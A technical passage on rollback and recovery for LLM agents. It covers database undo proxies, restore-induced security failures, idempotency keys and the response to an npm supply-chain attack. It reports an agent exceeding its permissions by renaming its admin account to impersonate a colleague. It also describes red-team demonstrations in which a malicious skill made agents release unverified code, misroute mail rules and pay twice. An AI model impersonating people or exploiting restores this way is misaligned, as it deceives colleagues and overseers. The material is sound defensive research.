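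The old value has to be recorded before the change, because it may be gone afterwards. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that agent frameworks often don't record which effects have already reached outside services. They describe a test in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of a repository. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. Changing the account name back would have been simple, but restoring the agent's own state would not have changed it.

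### How Planarian reverses database calls

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues presented in September 2026, automates compensation and combines it with a sandbox snapshot. In their example, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. If the developer restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain. Planarian returns both to the same moment, called a statepoint.

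For the remote part, the harness sends MCP calls to a proxy instead of directly to the database's MCP server. The proxy handles each call as follows:

1. It checks whether it can make the call reversible. If not, it rejects the call before anything runs.
2. It adds two statements to the agent's SQL statement, one before and one after. The first saves the old values of the rows that will change. The last records the keys, or unique identifiers, of the rows that the agent's statement affected.
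3. It runs all three statements as one transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does.
4. Once the transaction succeeds, it adds the reverse operation to an undo log.

Running everything in one transaction prevents a crash between steps from leaving a changed row with no saved value. The proxy also handles requests one at a time, so their exact order is known.

To create a statepoint, Planarian waits for running calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves its files and processes, and records the current position in the sequence of MCP calls. To return to the statepoint, it stops the sandbox, reverses every database call made since the statepoint, starting with the most recent, and then restores the files and processes.

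The table shows three changes to the shop's products. The agent raises the price of a mug, deletes the mug and adds a vase. The developer then returns to a statepoint from before the first change.

| Operation | What the proxy saves or uses | Products afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1: mug, £10; 2: lamp, £30 |
| Update the mug to £12 | Saves the old row: 1, mug, £10 | 1: mug, £12; 2: lamp, £30 |
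| Delete the mug | Saves the old row: 1, mug, £12 | 2: lamp, £30 |
| Insert a vase | Saves the new key: 3 | 2: lamp, £30; 3: vase, £20 |
| Undo the insert | Deletes the row with key 3 | 2: lamp, £30 |
| Undo the delete | Inserts 1, mug, £12 | 1: mug, £12; 2: lamp, £30 |
| Undo the update | Sets row 1 back to £10 | 1: mug, £10; 2: lamp, £30 |

Planarian has to undo the deletion before the update. If it undid the update first, there would be no mug to change, and undoing the deletion would then bring back the mug at £12, the wrong price.

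Unlike AgentRewind, Planarian keeps the model's whole context after a rollback. The harness adds a description of the restored state and earlier attempts, which serves the same purpose as AgentRewind's note.

Knowing what failed matters because undoing an action doesn't correct the decision behind it. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. By Claude's assessment, restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, so the proportions may not hold for coding agents.

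### What Planarian costs and covers

To measure how much Planarian slows an agent down, Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's actions and replayed them with and without Planarian. On 50 tasks in a PostgreSQL database, with a snapshot after every request and a rollback at the end, Planarian added 3% to the total time. Each database call took 1.3 times as long, but the calls were short compared with the time spent waiting for the model. On tasks that changed only local files and processes, Planarian added 1% in one set of nine tasks and less than 3% in another set of 16. Saving a full snapshot each time added 20% and 59% in those two sets, respectively.

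Most of the snapshot work happens while the agent waits for the model's next answer. With a faster model, less of that work would fit into the wait, so the overhead could rise. These tests measured time, not how reliably rollbacks restored the exact data. Planarian's fifteenfold improvement is in an agent's score in a Mario game and isn't evidence about databases.

The prototype can reverse only SQL changes made through a database's MCP server. Another service would need its own rules for what to save and how to reverse each call. Some calls, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed. Rejecting them is safe, but it also prevents an agent from completing tasks that require them.

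Like any gateway, the proxy doesn't cover calls that bypass it, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, so the sandbox has to block direct connections. The proxy saves the old values in the same transaction as the change, so they are probably in the same database and would be lost if the whole volume were deleted. Planarian users therefore still need a separate backup.

### When a colleague edits the same row

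Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent can read or modify. This is rarely true of a shop's production database, because customers and staff change it all day.

Suppose the agent raises the mug's price from £10 to £12. An hour later, a colleague sets it to £15 because the supplier now charges more. If the developer then undoes the agent's work, the reverse operation writes the saved price of £10 and erases the colleague's correction. Every step succeeds, so no error message appears.

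Undoing an insert can cause similar problems. If a customer orders the vase before the developer removes it, the database may block the deletion because an order refers to the vase. With other settings, it could delete the order too.

A safer undo would first check whether the row still contains what the agent wrote. If the mug still costs £12, the software can restore £10. If it now costs £15, the software should stop and show a person all three prices. Hermes applies the same rule to files in its ordinary rollback. Planarian's proxy, as described, records the keys of changed rows after each statement but not their new values, so it would have to save those too to make this check.

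This check doesn't find every consequence. Even if nobody has edited the row, a customer may have bought the mug at £12 while the wrong price was on the site, and restoring the price doesn't refund that customer.

### Restorable, compensable and irreversible effects

A change is restorable if the team or the service has kept the earlier state and can return to it. It is compensable if a new operation can reverse it but may leave some consequences behind. It is irreversible if its consequences are outside the control of both the team and the service. In IT Brew, Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rollback product for agents, gives bank transfers as an example of a change that is hard to undo for this reason.

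| What the agent did | Class | Best response | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted orders that are still in the restore window | Restorable | Save newer orders, then restore | Downtime |
| Deleted a Railway volume less than 48 hours ago | Restorable | Cancel the deletion | Downtime |
| Set a wrong price | Compensable | Write back the old price, if nobody has changed it since | Sales at the wrong price |
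| Created a meeting | Compensable | Cancel it | Confusion among people who saw the invitation |
| Sent private data to an outsider | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete it | Any copies |
| Sent a message that someone has read | Irreversible | Send a correction | What the reader knows or has already done |
| Published a package that others have installed | Irreversible | Withdraw it and warn users | Copies on their machines, as with postmark-mcp |

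Whether a change can be undone may depend on when someone tries to undo it and who they are. A deleted volume can't be restored after the 48 hours run out, unless another backup exists. The PocketOS deletion looked irreversible to Crane for more than a day, although Railway still had what it needed to restore the data.

A team can classify each tool before giving it to an agent. The team can allow restorable changes without a prompt if it has tested the restore, and require the old value to be saved before any compensable change. Irreversible actions need approval beforehand, with the full content on the screen, because a later review can only limit the damage. The same tool may need different rules for different uses. For example, a developer can delete a draft that an email tool has saved, but the same tool can also send that draft to every customer.

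## Security failures after a rollback and cleaning up after an attack

Restoring an earlier state can itself cause a security failure. Suppose a coding agent removes malicious code from a project, runs a security check and records that the project passed. If the developer then restores the files from before the clean-up but the agent keeps that record, the agent may release the malicious code as verified. The checkpoint worked correctly and the check was genuine, but the check applied to different files. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu et al., August 2026) studies how such failures arise.

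### What a restore combines

Wu and colleagues model an agent as a set of parts that change independently, such as the conversation, the project files and the running programs. A checkpoint saved at time *c* covers only the parts inside its recovery boundary. When someone restores it at a later time *r*, the agent resumes from this combination:

(covered parts at time *c*) + (uncovered parts in some other state) + (outside world at time *r*)

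After a rollback, a part of the system that the checkpoint doesn't cover may still be in its newest state because nothing reset it. It may also be in an older state, for instance if a crash forced it to restart from a template. Even restoring a checkpoint of a whole machine combines old state with new, because the checkpoint doesn't cover outside services such as GitHub, remote databases and mailboxes.

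The agent may never have been in this combined state before. Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity, which requires all security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects carried across a restore to be consistent with one valid, uninterrupted run. Such a run could not have produced a passing check alongside the uncleaned files. Continuity can also break after the restore if the agent does something that no uninterrupted run would allow, such as using a one-time approval twice.

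The table lists the five ways in which a restore can break continuity. Each has a short name, followed by the paper's own term.

| Failure | Coding example |
|---|---|
| Missing state (incomplete internal state coverage) | The agent's record that it validated a deployment file survives a crash, but the file returns to an unvalidated template. |
| Mixed state (inconsistent checkpoint state) | The conversation comes from after a patch passed its tests, and the files come from before the patch. |
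| Outside change (external state mismatch) | The agent resumes a deployment to a test address that the team has since pointed at production. |
| Different replay (unbound nondeterministic replay) | A random selection of tests finds a defect, but the selection drawn after the restore misses it and the build passes. |
| Forgotten effect (unrecorded external effects) | The agent creates a cloud key, loses the record of it and creates another, so the first stays active and nobody tracks it. |

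### Three demonstrations

Wu and colleagues turned three of these failures into attacks. In each, the attacker controlled one extension or outside service but did not alter the checkpoint.

| System | What went back | What did not go back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | The project files, to a version with malicious code | The agent's record that the cleaned version had passed a security check | The agent released the malicious version as verified |
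| Cline | The task history, to just before the agent added a forwarding rule to a test mailbox | The mail service, where a real mailbox was now selected | The agent added the rule to the real mailbox |
| LangGraph | The workflow, to a point where the user had approved a payment and it appeared unsent | The payment, which had already gone through | The agent paid twice under one approval |

The Hermes attack used a malicious skill that a recent detector did not flag. Most of the skill's text was ordinary advice on preparing a release, so a reviewer could easily miss it too.

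The researchers built these workflows for the demonstrations, and each had an avoidable weakness. The release step accepted an old check without comparing the files, the mail service applied the rule to whichever mailbox was selected, and the payment request had no stable identifier. The attacks therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often real workflows have these weaknesses.

### How often restores broke continuity

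Wu and colleagues also looked for these failures in ordinary work, using 347 task traces from the benchmarks TerminalBench and AgentBench. They ran each task on five systems with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and recorded which failures occurred. The table shows their counts as percentages of the 347 runs on each system.

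| System | Missing state | Mixed state | Outside change | Different replay | Forgotten effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

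The results differ mostly because the systems save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save project files, so missing state is almost inevitable when a task changes them. Hermes and Cline save the files but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation, and only these two produced mixed state. E2B saves a sandbox's files and memory together, which explains its two zeros. A team that keeps the agent's conversation outside the sandbox might not get the same result.

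The researchers counted a state as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. This includes many ordinary bugs, so these percentages are not rates of successful attacks. The researchers also built attacks from 30 of the failures, assuming that the agent had already loaded a malicious skill, and all 30 worked.

Forgotten effects were rare partly because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything on an outside service. An agent that opens pull requests and deploys code all day would have more opportunities to repeat an action. Wu and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank the systems, because the systems saved checkpoints at different moments.

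### Tying checks and approvals to what they cover

The simplest remedy is to repeat security checks after every restore. A team can also store a hash of the checked files with the check results and have the release job compare that hash with one computed from the files it is about to publish. In the Hermes demonstration, the hashes would have differed and the job could have stopped.

The equivalent for outside services is to name the exact target in every request. A forwarding rule that included the test mailbox's identifier would not have reached the real mailbox. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in the recorded runs, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning can change after a restore. They recommend saving concrete times, versions and identifiers instead.

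Restoring an agent can also give it back an approval that it has already used. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with a simulated approval service. The service accepted both attempts to reuse an approval when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals. The service that carries out the action should therefore keep this list, because restoring the agent doesn't erase it.

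Notes passed to the agent after a restore, like those in AgentRewind, can recreate the problem in the Hermes demonstration if they include claims such as "the tests passed". *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, by Yu and colleagues, therefore treats observations that depended on undone actions as history that the agent must verify again.

### Requests that can't take effect twice

Many services let a program attach a unique key, often called an idempotency key, to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action.

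This protection fails if the model makes up the key. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated payment references. In all 10 trials with a restore, the model generated a new reference, so the bank could not recognise the second request as a repeat and paid twice. None of the 10 trials without a restore produced a duplicate payment. The experiment was small and used only one model.

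Calculating the key from the text of the request doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may produce different content when it writes the request again. The harness should instead create the key from something that the restore doesn't change, such as the approval's identifier. In the LangGraph demonstration, the second payment request would then have had the same key as the first.

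For services that don't accept such keys, the harness can look for an existing result before it acts, for example by checking whether a pull request for issue 42 is already open.

### A record outside the checkpoint

The harness also needs a record of outside effects that survives a restore. Changing when the checkpoint is saved isn't enough. Wu and colleagues showed this with 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, interrupting each one between the outside action and the step that saved its completion. After the restore, 90 workflows repeated the action when it came before the save, and 93 skipped an action that had never happened when the save came first. The rates are high because the researchers timed every interruption for the worst moment.

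A harness can close this gap by combining the record with a unique key:

1. Before acting, it writes the planned action and its key to a log that checkpoints don't cover.
2. It sends the request with that key.
3. It adds the service's reply to the log.
4. After a restore, it checks the log before sending anything. If the log has a reply, the agent receives that reply. If the log has only the plan, the harness sends the request again with the same key.

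Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a system that would keep such a log in a proxy between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the logged ones. If a new call had the same purpose as a logged one, the proxy would return the earlier reply. If the agent had changed something important, such as the recipient, the proxy would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. The researchers haven't built ACRFence yet, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be deceived.

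None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. Users had reported duplicate emails in CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n, a workflow tool. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

### What a file rollback leaves behind after an attack

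After a malicious extension has run, restoring the project's files is only a small part of the recovery. The attacker may already have the developer's keys, and the malware may have installed itself elsewhere on the machine.

On 11 May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a set of tools for web developers, according to VentureBeat. The malware stole credentials and added commands to the project settings of Claude Code and VS Code. These commands ran again whenever the developer opened the project. The malware also installed a system service that survived a restart. Removing the package left the commands and the service in place.

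Most published guidance on such attacks covers npm packages and editor extensions. The steps it recommends also suit a malicious local MCP server or skill script, because those also run with the developer's permissions. If the server is remote, the team mainly has to revoke its access and find out what the agent sent it.

### Isolating the machine before revoking keys

The order of the response to Mini Shai-Hulud mattered. VentureBeat reports that, according to the security company Wiz, the system service deleted the home folder if the developer revoked stolen tokens before isolating the machine. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, also advises isolating the machine first. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* adds that the team should disable any unauthorised service before replacing credentials.

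Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a more cautious plan, in which the company would disconnect an infected machine, copy its disk for investigators and replace credentials only after confirming that the deletion mechanism was inactive.

Other guidance puts speed first. In *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (September 2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations hit by an earlier worm to replace all developer credentials immediately. The two approaches are partly compatible, since disconnecting a machine takes minutes and the team can revoke keys from a clean one. But copying the disk first can take hours, during which the attacker can still use the keys. If the machine has a recent backup elsewhere, losing its files is usually less serious than leaving a production key active.

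The team should replace every secret the machine could reach, as Snyk advises, not just those it knows the attacker took. This includes credentials held by MCP servers, because a malicious skill may reach every service connected to the agent, according to Snyk. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket recommends starting with npm tokens, followed by GitHub access, Amazon cloud keys, tokens for the secrets store Vault, and then those for Kubernetes, which runs server software. Starting with npm makes sense against a worm that uses stolen tokens to publish more malicious packages.

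Missing a single exposed credential during cleanup can leave an attacker with access. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company replaced its exposed credentials after the malware ran on 11 May, but overlooked one. Sixty hours later, an attacker used access from the leak to make a malicious commit, then copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs didn't pay, and it then suspended all its GitHub applications, including those it had no reason to suspect.

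### Removing the extension and rebuilding

The next step is to remove the extension from every machine and from the team's allowlist and private registry. Infinum used its device-management software to scan all its computers at once, so it didn't depend on each engineer to check. CISA also recommends searching for cached copies of malicious packages, because a later installation could use one.

The team then has to inspect the places where malware can arrange to run again:

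- the agent's settings, hooks, skills and standing instructions, both in the project and in the home folder
- its list of MCP servers, since an injected agent can add a lasting entry
- the editor's task files
- system services and other programs that start with the computer

It is safer to read these files without opening the project in an editor or coding agent, because opening it may start the malware.

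Rebuilding a machine that ran the malware is more reliable than searching for every changed file. VPN Central's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials* recommends rebuilding automated build machines from a clean image and reinstalling packages from a clean lockfile, which lists their exact versions. A developer's laptop needs the same rebuild if nobody can tell what the malware changed.

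The team should restore only a backup or checkpoint made before the extension was installed. A later sandbox snapshot could restart the malware along with the agent's other programs. A snapshot from before the installation may still contain the stolen keys, which is another reason to revoke them before restoring anything.

### Which logs are needed

Investigators need logs from outside the infected machine, since the malware may have altered the local ones. Grafana Labs checked logs from GitHub, its cloud providers, Vault, Kubernetes, the login service Okta and the machines themselves. VPN Central's list also includes package publishing history and outbound network traffic.

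| Log | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Agent transcripts and installation history | When the extension arrived and what the agent did with it |
| GitHub audit and automated-job logs | Which repositories someone copied, changed or created |
| Package publishing history | Releases that nobody on the team made |
| Cloud, Vault and login logs | Where and when someone used a stolen credential |
| Firewall and other network logs | Whether a machine contacted the attacker's server |

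The team should save these logs early, since services may delete old entries. The search should also cover the time before the known attack. Infinum chose the period from 29 April to 12 May, and according to Socket, the campaign began on 29 April.

### Reviewing pushed code and published packages

Cleaning the developer's machine doesn't remove malicious code the attacker has already pushed or published under the developer's name. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the TanStack attack compromised a developer who worked on Nx Console, an extension for VS Code. Attackers used that access to publish a malicious version, which automatic updates delivered to other developers. One of them worked at GitHub, and the attackers used that employee's device to copy internal repositories. CyberScoop reports that GitHub considered the attackers' figure of 3,800 repositories broadly consistent with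 its own findings.

The team therefore has to check every commit, branch, automated job and release made with an exposed credential. It should withdraw malicious packages and warn their users. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, also advises looking for unexpected copies of repositories and unfamiliar workflow files. Signed packages need the same review, because the worm took over TanStack's real build process. Snyk notes that the malicious versions therefore had genuine certificates of origin.

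Grafana Labs staff reverted all changes made by the GitHub application accounts linked to the attacker. They scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes in one critical repository. Mandiant, which investigated separately, found no evidence that the attacker had altered code delivered to users. Grafana Labs kept each repository frozen until staff had reviewed it fully and moved it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.
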